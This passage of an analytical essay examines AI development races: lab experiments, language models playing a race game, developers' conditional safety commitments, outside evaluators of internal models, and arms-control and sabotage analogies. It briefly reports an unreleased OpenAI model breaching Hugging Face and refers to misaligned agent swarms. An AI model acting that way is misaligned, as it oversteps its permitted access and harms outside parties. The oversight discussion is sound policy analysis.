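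The player with more steps won a prize of 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared it. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose all earnings from the race. The probability of a setback was the share of the winner's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The loser faced no such risk. After each round, the players could see each other's moves, progress, earnings and accumulated risk.

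The table shows what the rules imply for a player's average earnings in a race of nine rounds, the expected length.

| What happens | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always play safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| The player makes one unsafe move, and the rival stays safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| The player makes one unsafe move, and the rival copies it in the next round | 59 | 56 | 54 |
| Both always play unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

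A single unsafe move wins the whole prize at little risk against a rival who always plays safe. A rival who copies the move restores the tie, which removes the gain at the two higher risk levels. From round five, however, there is a one-in-five chance that the race ends before the rival can reply. That is enough to make an unsafe move in round five profitable on average, even at a maximum risk of 90 per cent.

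Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people and analysed the choices of 338. From the second round on, players chose the unsafe move 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time when it was 60 or 90 per cent. The researchers had planned to compare the 60 and 90 per cent versions, and found no effect of risk between them. They added the 10 per cent version later, and its difference from the others is not significant in regressions that control for players' backgrounds. Players' choices in a separate gambling task did not predict how often they played unsafe.

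The researchers conclude that competition mattered more than risk, but players who found the risk hard to calculate could have behaved the same way.

The best predictor of an unsafe move was the rival's previous move. Among players who had just played safe, the odds of switching to unsafe were about 1.9 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe. The analysis controls for the gap in progress, so players seem to have been responding to history as well as to the current state. But some pairs may have been riskier throughout. In a second analysis that allows for this, the odds ratio falls to about 1.3 and is no longer significant at the 5 per cent level.

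The finding in the paper's title is also less certain than the title suggests. After a round in which both players played safe, players who were behind were more likely to play unsafe, but this result is statistically significant in only one of the two full regressions. After a player's own unsafe move, the estimated relationship reverses, and players who were ahead were more likely to play unsafe again. These analyses were not planned in advance, and Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading them as evidence of cause and effect.

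The race differs from Fudenberg and Koh's disaster model in who bears the risk. Only a winner can suffer a setback, so holding back protects no one else, and a player who has fallen behind risks a setback from playing unsafe only if they catch up. Two AI firms that feared a shared catastrophe would have a reason to hold back that these players lacked.

### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, put AI language models in this race and compared them with the human players. In the two-player comparison, each of seven models played against copies of itself, giving 60 player records per model. The prompts gave the current state and both players' previous moves.

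The table shows how often players chose the unsafe move in the first five rounds and which information best predicted that choice over the race.

| Players | Unsafe moves | Best predictor |
|---|---|---|
| People | 56% | Rival's previous move |
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Gap in progress |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's previous move |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | None stood out |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% | Maximum risk, for two of the three |

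GPT-5.4-nano played unsafe about as often as people did, but apparently for different reasons. The models' play was also less varied. When Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play, people followed all eleven. Claude Opus 5, which played unsafe 33 per cent of the time, followed only two, and both began with a safe move by each side. Some of this difference is expected because the human sample contained hundreds of individuals and each model sample contained one model.

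Changing the prompt could reverse how a model's position in the race affected its choices. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano played unsafe 20 per cent of the time when leading and 33 per cent when last. When the prompt described the company's executive as a risk-taker, the model played unsafe 63 per cent of the time when leading and 50 per cent when last.

A model may also choose a sensible-looking move without keeping track of the race. Pham and colleagues tested this in Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not among the seven. It correctly answered 97 per cent of questions about the rules, but only 37 per cent of those that required working out the current state and 22 per cent of those about how a move would change that state. Its play also depended on arbitrary labels. When the letters P and Q replaced "safe" and "unsafe", the story around the game affected its choices only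 if P was the safe move.

For the seven models, it is therefore unclear whether a weak response to the rival's progress was a strategy or a failure to follow the game. The results are better evidence of how these models respond to these prompts than of how an AI company, or an AI agent acting for one, would behave in a real race.

### Hiding the rival's progress

None of these experiments ran the same race both with the rival's stock visible and with it hidden. Huck and Müller varied the accuracy of a report, but the report described a single move rather than a stock that grew over time. Comparing the hidden rivals in *Preemption Games* with the visible ones in the AI race would reveal little about the effect of visibility, because the two games differ in almost every other way.

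The AI race could easily be adapted so that players see each other's moves and progress one round later than they do now. The chance that a late unsafe move would go unanswered would then rise from 20 to 36 per cent, so players who hold back for fear of a response should play unsafe more often. But if people play unsafe mainly because they have just seen a rival do so, the delay could instead slow the spread of unsafe play.

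## Conditional promises by AI developers

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause in AI development if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed but added that such a deal would be very hard to enforce. Fudenberg and Koh open *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and infer that each firm would like to slow down, but only if its rivals did the same.

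A promise to slow down if others do is a conditional commitment. Some AI developers have written such commitments into their safety policies. Whether these can restrain a race depends on their exact wording and on how much each developer can learn about the others.

### The four parts of a conditional promise

A conditional promise needs a state that triggers it, someone to judge whether that state has arrived, a response, and a reason for others to believe the response will follow. Steg's falling price trigger has all four. The state is the two firms' stocks, which each firm can judge from the price and demand. If one firm jumps ahead, the other responds by catching up, and this response is credible because it is profitable.

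An AI developer's conditional promise can fail in several ways. "We will slow down if our rivals are careful" doesn't define "careful". Even with a clear definition, a rival may hide the relevant facts, or the firm that made the promise may be the only judge of them. The firm may also break its promise if keeping it would lose money.

A developer may promise to be more careful when its rivals are careful, or reserve the right to be less careful when they are not. In the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's disaster model, pacing requires both kinds of response.

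### Commitments that read each other

Conditional promises can be circular. Suppose developer A will wait if B has promised to wait, and B will wait if A has. These promises are equally consistent with both waiting and with neither waiting. *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet, 2010) avoids this circularity by having each player pick a commitment device from a fixed list, where every pair of devices determines what both players do. In any two-player game, such devices can support every achievable combination of payoffs that gives each player at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent.

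Moshe Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) describes a concrete version, in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other's code before it acts. In the two-plant example, both firms could submit the program "Wait if the other program is identical to this one, and otherwise build two plants early." If both do, each expects to earn 3. If A submits anything else, B's program builds two plants early, and A can do no better than stay out and earn nothing.

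If A's program also builds two plants early, both firms lose more than 3. A firm free to change its mind would back down at that point, but a program can't, so the threat is credible. However, using programs doesn't determine which outcome the firms reach. They could equally well choose programs under which A builds early and earns 4 while B stays out, because B cannot guarantee itself more than zero.

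Both results assume that the players know each other's payoffs. Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton drop this assumption in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023). In their model, a device can also verifiably reveal its owner's private information, and can make that disclosure depend on the other side's device. For example, a firm that is behind may be willing to show how far behind it is, but only to a rival that has committed not to exploit the information. The paper gives conditions under which such devices lead to an outcome that the players could not jointly improve on even if they had known everything from the start.

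In all three models, the players must see each other's commitments in full before they act, and must know that the commitments will be carried out automatically. DiGiovanni and Clifton's model also requires a way to verify what a player reveals. Players don't need to monitor the monthly growth of a rival's stock, because a rival bound by its commitment can't deviate from it later.

A published safety policy meets the first requirement, since any rival can read it. But people at the developer decide whether to follow it and can rewrite it, so rivals still need to monitor what the developer does.

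### What the developers have written down

Until 24 February 2026, Anthropic promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It dropped that promise in version 3.0 of its safety policy, which took effect that day. Anthropic explains in the introduction to version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, that if one developer paused for safety while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments had not seemed to make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted by PC Gamer.

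In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that only statements of intent remain, though he grants that Anthropic had technically reserved the right to make the change. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, is less critical. GovAI's reviewers prefer honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't follow in practice, but they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

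Anthropic replaced the old promise with three conditional ones, in an appendix on competitors. A separate clause covers what Anthropic must do if it justifies going ahead partly by arguing that rivals' models already pose most of the risk.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework so that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

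Google DeepMind's condition is the broadest. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company describes some measures as recommendations for the whole industry and says its adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

| Clause | State | Who judges | Response | What backs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, when ahead | It has a "highly capable" model or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | Anthropic | Delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead | Board oversight, public risk reports |
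| Anthropic, when competitors are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make the same argument | Anthropic | Match or exceed their risk reduction, with delays if needed | As above |
| Anthropic, when a competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence of a significant improvement that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Anthropic | A significant effort to match it, not necessarily a delay | As above |
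| Anthropic, when industry-wide risk is high | Its case for going ahead rests partly on the risk from other developers | Anthropic | It may go ahead, but must publish a comparison with competitors | Approval by the board and a separate trust if the argument is decisive |
| OpenAI | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI | It may relax its requirements within limits | Public acknowledgement |
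| Google DeepMind | Whether other developers adopt similar protocols | Google DeepMind | It may or may not apply its own | Nothing specific |

In every row, the company that made the promise also judges whether the condition holds.

### A leader that promises to wait

Anthropic's clause for a leader resembles the leader's part of the pacing profile. In the disaster example, waiting benefited the leader only if both firms paced afterwards, so the value of this clause to Anthropic depends on what happens after it loses its lead.

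The second clause could provide the joint restraint that should follow, but it binds Anthropic only if every relevant competitor is careful. If each competitor independently has an 80 per cent chance of meeting the standard, three competitors would all meet it 51 per cent of the time, and five would all meet it only 33 per cent of the time.

Neither clause applies if Anthropic has a close rival but can't tell how careful that rival is, because one clause requires clear evidence and the other requires strong evidence. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know which scenario it is in. In April 2026 it added that it might also pause in other circumstances, but a rival could not rely on that statement of willingness. When progress is hidden, these clauses therefore tend to leave everyone free to race.

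The first clause also gives a follower a reason to keep quiet. As long as Anthropic believes that nobody else is close, it has to wait until it can show that its model is safe, and the follower gains ground. A follower with a nearly equal model would do well to keep it secret. In the capacity race, by contrast, a firm wanted its rival to see its plants. (A company that is courting investors may prefer to exaggerate its progress, which would bring the wait to an early end.)

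Anthropic also controls the definition of the state. A model counts as highly capable once Anthropic concludes that it crosses a threshold for automating AI research. The two tests are whether Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, and whether AI has doubled the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much as two would have before. If a normal year multiplies effective computing power by 9, a year at double pace multiplies it by 81.

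Anthropic revised this threshold on 2 April and again on 8 July, and admits that it has proved difficult to put into practice. On 10 November it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the safety document for Anthropic's newest released model, dated 9 November, had put that model below the threshold. Both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other about the company's rate of progress. But a rival trying to predict Anthropic's behaviour would need to know which one counts. If a highly capable model is imminent, the first half of the leader's clause is satisfied, and whether the clause applies depends on Anthropic's evidence about its competitors.

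Rivals may also get no warning if the promise changes. Anthropic's board approves changes to the policy in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect, so a rival that had slowed down because of a clause might not learn of its removal until that day.

Keeping a promise to wait is expensive for a leader. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's October share filing as saying that its core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it will lose to rivals if it fails. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes an opposing incentive. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and that those companies then take much more interest in the practice. This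 recruiting benefit could cover the cost of visible safeguards, but it is less likely to cover a delay of several months, which gives up far more revenue.

### A threat to relax

OpenAI's condition is easier to check than Anthropic's because it depends on a release, which is public. But it does not cover what a rival does with a model before release, so a competitor could use a dangerous system inside its own laboratories to speed up research without triggering the condition.

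Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as OpenAI published it. The clause is a weak deterrent by design, because OpenAI can recover only part of the time a rival gains by skipping safeguards. OpenAI must stay more protective than the rival and must not add meaningfully to the overall risk. The threat would deter more without those limits, but carrying it out would also do more harm. The clause therefore serves mainly as a way for OpenAI to loosen its own commitments if it comes under pressure.

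In May, OpenAI (2026) described its Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach to severe risks. By August it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The rewrite followed a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by an unreleased OpenAI model. A condition about releases would not cover such an incident, because the model caused harm outside the company without being released.

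### From an open letter to a 14-day wait

In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. The letter, which had more than 1,300 signatories according to Fudenberg and Koh, urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing frontier AI. Fist, Khan and colleagues examined the letter's claims in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* and found empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research.

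In September, Amodei took up the idea. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up its own development since about the summer, and the Hugging Face incident showed what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
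3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. The other two depend on what others do, and Amodei notes that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. Their statements showed rivals that they might be willing to pace, but didn't commit any of them to a speed. In Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, where racing and pacing are both equilibria, even a nonbinding statement could help if it changed what each firm expected its rival to do. Below that range, a firm prefers to race even if it expects its rival to pace, so such a statement can't help.

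Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The speed limit would be a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help build the next one, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), which summarises an Axios report.

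Anthropic also took two steps without waiting for a law. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research aimed at making future models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

Neither step depends on what rivals do. The 14-day wait starts when Anthropic's own training run ends, and it is the same whether OpenAI is pausing or racing. Because the wait is fixed, it gives rivals no new reason to hold back, though it can show that waiting is possible and give evaluators a chance to practise.

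The wait is also short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes that Anthropic will go through six more generations of models before AI reaches a critical level, and calls the offer hopelessly inadequate. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months, which overlaps with the extra year or two that Amodei says could greatly reduce the danger. Both totals overstate the delay, because researchers can keep working with the previous model while they wait.

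Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls Dario's essay a step in the right direction but argues that making the risk very low would require many years of slowdown. The United States doesn't have that long a lead over China, so a domestic limit wouldn't last long enough. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate.

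A law would change two of the four parts. Someone other than the developer would judge compliance, and penalties would back the response. The law would also make the condition unnecessary, since each company could slow down knowing the others had to as well.

It is uncertain whether Congress will regulate AI. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's call was poorly received outside Anthropic, though the heads of other laboratories also called for limits that week. OpenAI's leaders said that developers should prove their safety measures before building smarter systems. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects interest in legislation to grow once the Democrats take control of Congress in January, but says the White House may resist.

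Someone would also have to measure what the law limits. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* favours a ceiling on risk, enforced by outside assessors, and gives 1 per cent existential risk a month as an example. A company that stayed just under that ceiling would still run a risk of about 11 per cent over a year. To enforce the ceiling, auditors would need to tell when staff were using AI to automate AI research. Anthropic's 14-day wait raises the same problem, because the new model may still do other work during the wait. For example, a study of why models deceive their users might also show how to make them more capable.

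### Whom a speed limit would protect

Critics suspect the leading companies want rules that keep others out. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan regulatory capture, meaning that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but notes that Anthropic was winning that race when its chief executive asked for a slowdown. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports similar doubts about an earlier call for a pause, which came days after Anthropic confidentially filed to sell shares to the public.

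Amodei's wording partly supports the critics. He writes that coordinated pacing would let developers take time for safety work without losing their commercial advantage.

The disaster model can show how much a speed limit might favour the leader. In the earlier example, the follower starts 0.1 behind a leader on the safety threshold and can catch up. A uniform speed limit would instead hold both firms to the speed of safety from the start, so the gap would never close.

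| Arrangement | Leader's value | Follower's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 0.345 | 0.345 |
| The follower catches up, then both pace | 0.370 | 0.469 |
| Both keep to a uniform speed limit | 0.400 | 0.400 |

Each figure is per unit of the firm's own initial profit. Compared with the pacing profile, the uniform limit is worth 8 per cent more to the leader and 15 per cent less to the follower. The leader also continues to earn 35 per cent more than the follower for as long as the limit lasts. Both firms still do better under the limit than they would in a race.

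The critics therefore have a point about who gains most, but it is an objection to a uniform limit more than to pacing. In the model, only the leading capability creates danger, so holding back the follower makes nobody safer. A limit only on AI systems that advance the industry's frontier would let followers catch up. This conclusion would be weaker if followers tended to have poorer safeguards, because their systems could then be dangerous in ways the model leaves out.

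Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks has suggested a different remedy, in which the laboratories slow down without asking for anything in return and are disciplined by product liability rather than a system of approvals. A firm in the middle range will not slow down for nothing in return, but liability could change that. If a company had to pay for the harm it caused others, it would have more to lose from a disaster, and it would hold back without needing to see what its rivals were doing. But a catastrophe could easily cost more than any company owns, and the company would then have no reason to worry about the part it couldn't pay.

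### What outsiders can see of internal models

Anthropic's conditions depend on what competitors have developed or will soon develop, much of which is hidden. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, cites work by METR, a non-profit evaluator, to motivate its assumption that capabilities stay hidden until deployment.

Anthropic's policy limits how long some of its models can go undisclosed. The company publishes a risk report every three to six months, describing its models as of a date up to 30 days earlier. If it determines between reports that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The 30 days begin when Anthropic makes that determination, so the observation lag can be as long as 30 days plus the time the company takes to decide. Pacing can be sustained only if the lag does not exceed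 a maximum, which shrinks as development speeds up.

Embedded evaluators could shorten the lag. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have employee-like access, and compared them to the bank examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

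OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. A delay of some weeks may matter little to the public, but a rival deciding whether to keep holding back would meanwhile be acting on outdated information.

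METR reported its first large finding from this kind of access on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers.

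A competitor could use that estimate because it came from an outsider with access to internal data and described the situation in October, only shortly before it appeared in early November. METR also judged that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, so METR gave rivals information that the company's own report had not.

But detecting a rival's acceleration helps sustain restraint only if the rival expected to be caught and cared about the response. Anthropic and OpenAI had no agreed pace, so OpenAI had no breach to punish. OpenAI would naturally react to the estimate by hurrying, much as volunteers in the experimental AI race tended to play unsafe after their rival had.

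The redactions are a bigger obstacle when a company wants to prove that it is holding back. A rival would want to see what the company was training and what its best internal model could do, but those facts are also the most useful to someone trying to catch up. Anthropic's policy has the same trade-off. An outside reviewer of a risk report may see almost everything and publish its disagreements, but it may not publish confidential details such as a model's architecture, cost or size. The public therefore gets an expert's opinion of whether the risk is acceptable, while a rival learns much less about Anthropic's capabilities.

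The evaluators' work therefore reassures the public more than it informs rivals, although coarse estimates of speed such as METR's do give rivals some information. Anthropic's second clause requires strong evidence about every competitor with a highly capable model, and the evaluators' work falls well short of that. Only some developers have embedded evaluators, and the scope of their work varies. Amodei notes that a White House accord has encouraged similar steps across the industry, which might eventually fill some of the gaps.

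An outside evaluator could improve the signal without the companies showing each other their methods. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so in principle it could check both against one agreed limit and publish only whether each had kept to it. The companies could also make the arrangement conditional, with METR publishing nothing about either until both had agreed. This is close to the disclosure devices that DiGiovanni and Clifton describe. The companies would first need a limit that an evaluator could measure, and probably government permission to agree on one.

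## Conditional restraint between rival states

Two AI companies can let one evaluator check them both, or ask their government to hold them to a limit. Rival countries have no government above them, so each has to rely on what it can see of the other and on how it is prepared to respond. In van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw's arms race model, countries bought fewer weapons when they could see each other's. The model assumes they see those weapons exactly, but real countries often miscount them.

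### Replying in kind to a misread rival

A country can try to slow an arms race without a treaty by cutting its own programme and waiting to see whether its rival follows. George Downs and David Rocke study this kind of exchange in *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*. They cite a 1985 proposal by the physicist Richard Garwin that the United States temporarily halve its nuclear forces, invite the Soviet Union to do the same within six weeks, and make the cut permanent if the Soviets did so.

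In Downs and Rocke's simulation, the cost of adding weapons rises with the square of the increase, and a country that ignored its rival would add the same number every time. A country has a reason to add fewer only if its rival will respond by adding fewer too.

Miscounting can undo restraint between states that match each other's arms production. Suppose West and East would each build 10 missiles a year if they ignored each other, but have gradually cut production to 4 by matching what the other built the year before. If each now overcounts the other's production by one missile every year, both build 5 the next year, then 6, and are back at 10 after six years.

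Partial replies slow this escalation. If each country builds halfway between its own last number and its rival's, the same miscount adds only half a missile a year, and the return to 10 takes twelve years. A tolerance band can stop the escalation altogether. If each country ignores differences of up to two missiles, both stay at 4, though a rival could exploit the band here too.

Partial replies also help with a single large error. If East once misreads West's 4 missiles as 10, and each country exactly matches what it thinks the other last built, the two alternate between building 10 and 4 forever, an average of 7 each. If each instead moves only halfway from its own last number toward the other's, both settle at 5.5.

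Caution wastes part of a genuine offer. In what Downs and Rocke call cautious reciprocity, a country answers a cooperative gesture with a smaller one, and matches its rival fully only once the rival has matched it. Suppose West cuts its missiles from 10 to 4 and East responds by cutting from 10 to 7. If West then matches East, it goes back up to 7 and both stay there, so half of West's cut is lost. But if West's cut was a trick, East has given up only 3 missiles instead of 6.

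Downs and Rocke also built a bias into how countries perceive each other. They remark that a larger bias would make tacit bargaining almost impossible, and that a smaller one would be historically naive. In *Arms Races and Cooperation*, Downs, Rocke and Siverson list other obstacles, including deliberate misrepresentation and poor intelligence. Whether both sides know about a mistake may also matter. In *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2025) argue that public misperceptions eventually lead to cooperation, while private ones lead to conflict.

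A country can misread a rival's intentions as well as its stock. According to Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, many Americans believe a race with China is already under way, but China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). If that is right, an American policy of replying in kind would respond to something China has not done, and China might then respond in turn.

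### What an inspection gives away

Inspectors could correct such mistakes. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains why countries so often refuse to let them in. Inspections have to reveal enough to show that a country is complying, but not so much that its rival would gain by attacking it or by arming to exploit the weaknesses inspectors find.

Some invented numbers show how their condition for compliance works. Suppose a secret weapons programme costs a country 1 per period and has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding in that period. Success would be worth 40, so a period of cheating brings an average net gain of 3. If a deal is worth 10 to the country, it will comply as long as cheating carries at least a 30 per cent chance of losing the deal. Its rival always notices a finished weapon, which accounts for 10 of those percentage points. To make up the other 20, the rival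 must detect an unfinished programme about 22 per cent of the time.

If the programme had a 20 per cent chance of success and nothing else changed, the rival would need about a 63 per cent chance of detecting it. If inspections could safely provide at most a 50 per cent chance of detection, because anything more intrusive would reveal enough to make an attack worthwhile, a deal would be possible for the slower programme but not for the faster one.

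If inspections revealed nothing of military value, a deal would always be possible, however quickly a country could arm. With perfect monitoring, each side would know at once if the other broke the deal and could respond exactly as it would have without one. Meanwhile, both sides would save the cost of the race.

| Negotiation | What rivals could see without inspections | What inspections would have exposed | Result |
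|---|---|---|---|
| Large warships between the world wars | Years of construction, mostly in the open | Nothing, because none were needed | Treaties |
| Air and land forces in the same period | Little, because civilian factories and reservists could quickly switch to military use | Britain's low stocks and gaps in American defences in the Philippines | No agreement |
| Iraq's weapons programmes after 1991 | Little | How Saddam Hussein protected himself | No deal, then war |
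| Intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s | Little, because the launchers moved around | Details of other missiles | A treaty, after negotiators narrowed the inspections |

A country that cannot see inside a rival's programmes cannot tell whether the rival is cheating or only protecting its secrets. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, which senior American officials took as evidence that it had something to hide. Coe and Vaynman conclude that Iraq was mainly protecting the regime. The office that was supposed to hide the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam, and the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams.

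The missile treaty shows how inspections can verify compliance while limiting what they reveal. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept them itself. The final plan gave inspectors access to one production site, where a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type but revealed no technical details about other missiles. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could also limit disclosure by reporting only whether a country had complied, provided that both sides trusted it.

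They chose the cases themselves, and they judge the severity of each trade-off partly from officials' statements in negotiations whose outcomes were known. But the arms races in these cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries, so the theory covers much of what it is meant to explain.

### Counting chips and judging their use

An AI data centre, like a battleship, is hard to hide. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) note in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the most advanced AI development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings so large and hot that a country cannot easily put them underground. Satellite images can show the buildings and their cooling equipment. Permits and power connections limit how much electricity a site can draw, and chip sales roughly limit how many processors it can hold.

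The work inside a data centre is more like that of the aircraft factories of the 1930s, because the same chips can serve customers or train a new model. Suppose West can estimate the number of East's chips to within 25 per cent, but East may be using anything from a tenth to nine tenths of them to train its strongest model. West's highest estimate of the computing power behind that model is then 15 times its lowest. Even a perfect count of the chips would only reduce the ratio to 9. If East might also have found an algorithm that does the same work with half the computing power, either ratio doubles.

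Observers also struggle to judge how capable a finished system is. Rendall and colleagues write that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that existing assessments of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. Two countries may therefore look at the same evidence and each conclude that it is ahead. Rendall and colleagues add that a country could enter a confrontation without knowing that a secret cyberattack had already compromised its systems.

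Counting a rival's chips is still useful even if it can't reveal a breach. In Gan's example of a pause between two countries, growing stocks of computing power shortened the time a cheating country would need to catch up. A country that knows how many chips its rival has can therefore estimate how quickly it would have to detect a breach.

Verification proposals try to link chips to their use. Hendrycks and Khoja mention checking where chips are and inspecting data centres with the help of AI. In September 2025, they called ideas for how countries could implement such measures early but promising, and doubted that countries would hurry to adopt them without a strong reason. In May 2026, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) still listed the lack of ways to verify AI agreements among the practical obstacles to a pause.

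Coe and Vaynman's trade-off applies to both proposals. A register of chip locations shows whether any chips are missing, but it is also a list of targets. An inspector who can tell that a data centre is training a forbidden model may also learn how its owner trains models, which is the information a follower would most want. AI inspectors might eventually work like the missile sensor, examining everything and reporting only whether the site complies, but each country would have to be sure that the other had not tampered with the inspector.

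Embedded evaluators face a milder form of the same problem, since one company's secrets will not help another to plan an attack.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

If countries cannot agree on inspections, they may turn to threats. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a system of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, in which a country that makes an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI has its project sabotaged by rivals.

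The strategy is state-contingent because the response depends on how close the rival currently is to dominance. Its clearest stated trigger is an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research with full autonomy.

According to AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy*, rivals have reason to make such threats because a country that builds superintelligence will either keep control of it, and could then undermine their security, or lose control, which could endanger everyone. The rivals could also carry out the threats, because data centres are easy to find, most laboratories have weak security, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. Reducing these vulnerabilities would take time and money that the project's owner needs for the race.

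The threat of sabotage should be credible without a treaty. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that countries would be tempted to sabotage each other's projects anyway, and that it is safer to make the sabotage predictable. They recommend that countries discuss their limits openly and start with mild sabotage that can escalate. They also hope that countries under such threats would come to prefer inspections.

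Some critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND point out that a country that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well continue. This objection is stronger the more money the country has already spent. Suppose a project costs 10 and would be worth 50 if it succeeded. If sabotage stops it nine times in ten, the project is worth only 5 on average, so a country that has not started will stay out. A country that has already spent the 10 has nothing more to lose, so it will continue for the one-in-ten chance of success. The threat works best before a country builds its data centres, which is also when rivals know least about its plans.

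Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would be useful even against a country determined to race, because that country would have to spend resources on protection and might choose less dangerous methods. This is a fair reply, but it supports the threat only as a way to slow a race, not to prevent one.

Detecting the trigger is harder. Even Anthropic has had difficulty applying its threshold for automated AI research, and it can see inside its own laboratory, whereas a foreign intelligence service would have to make the same judgement from outside. David Abecassis, another critic, warns that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years, and that better monitoring would let countries set an earlier limit. They add that deterrence doesn't need an exact limit, since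 nobody has taken down the US power grid even though the United States has never specified which cyberattacks it would answer with nuclear weapons.

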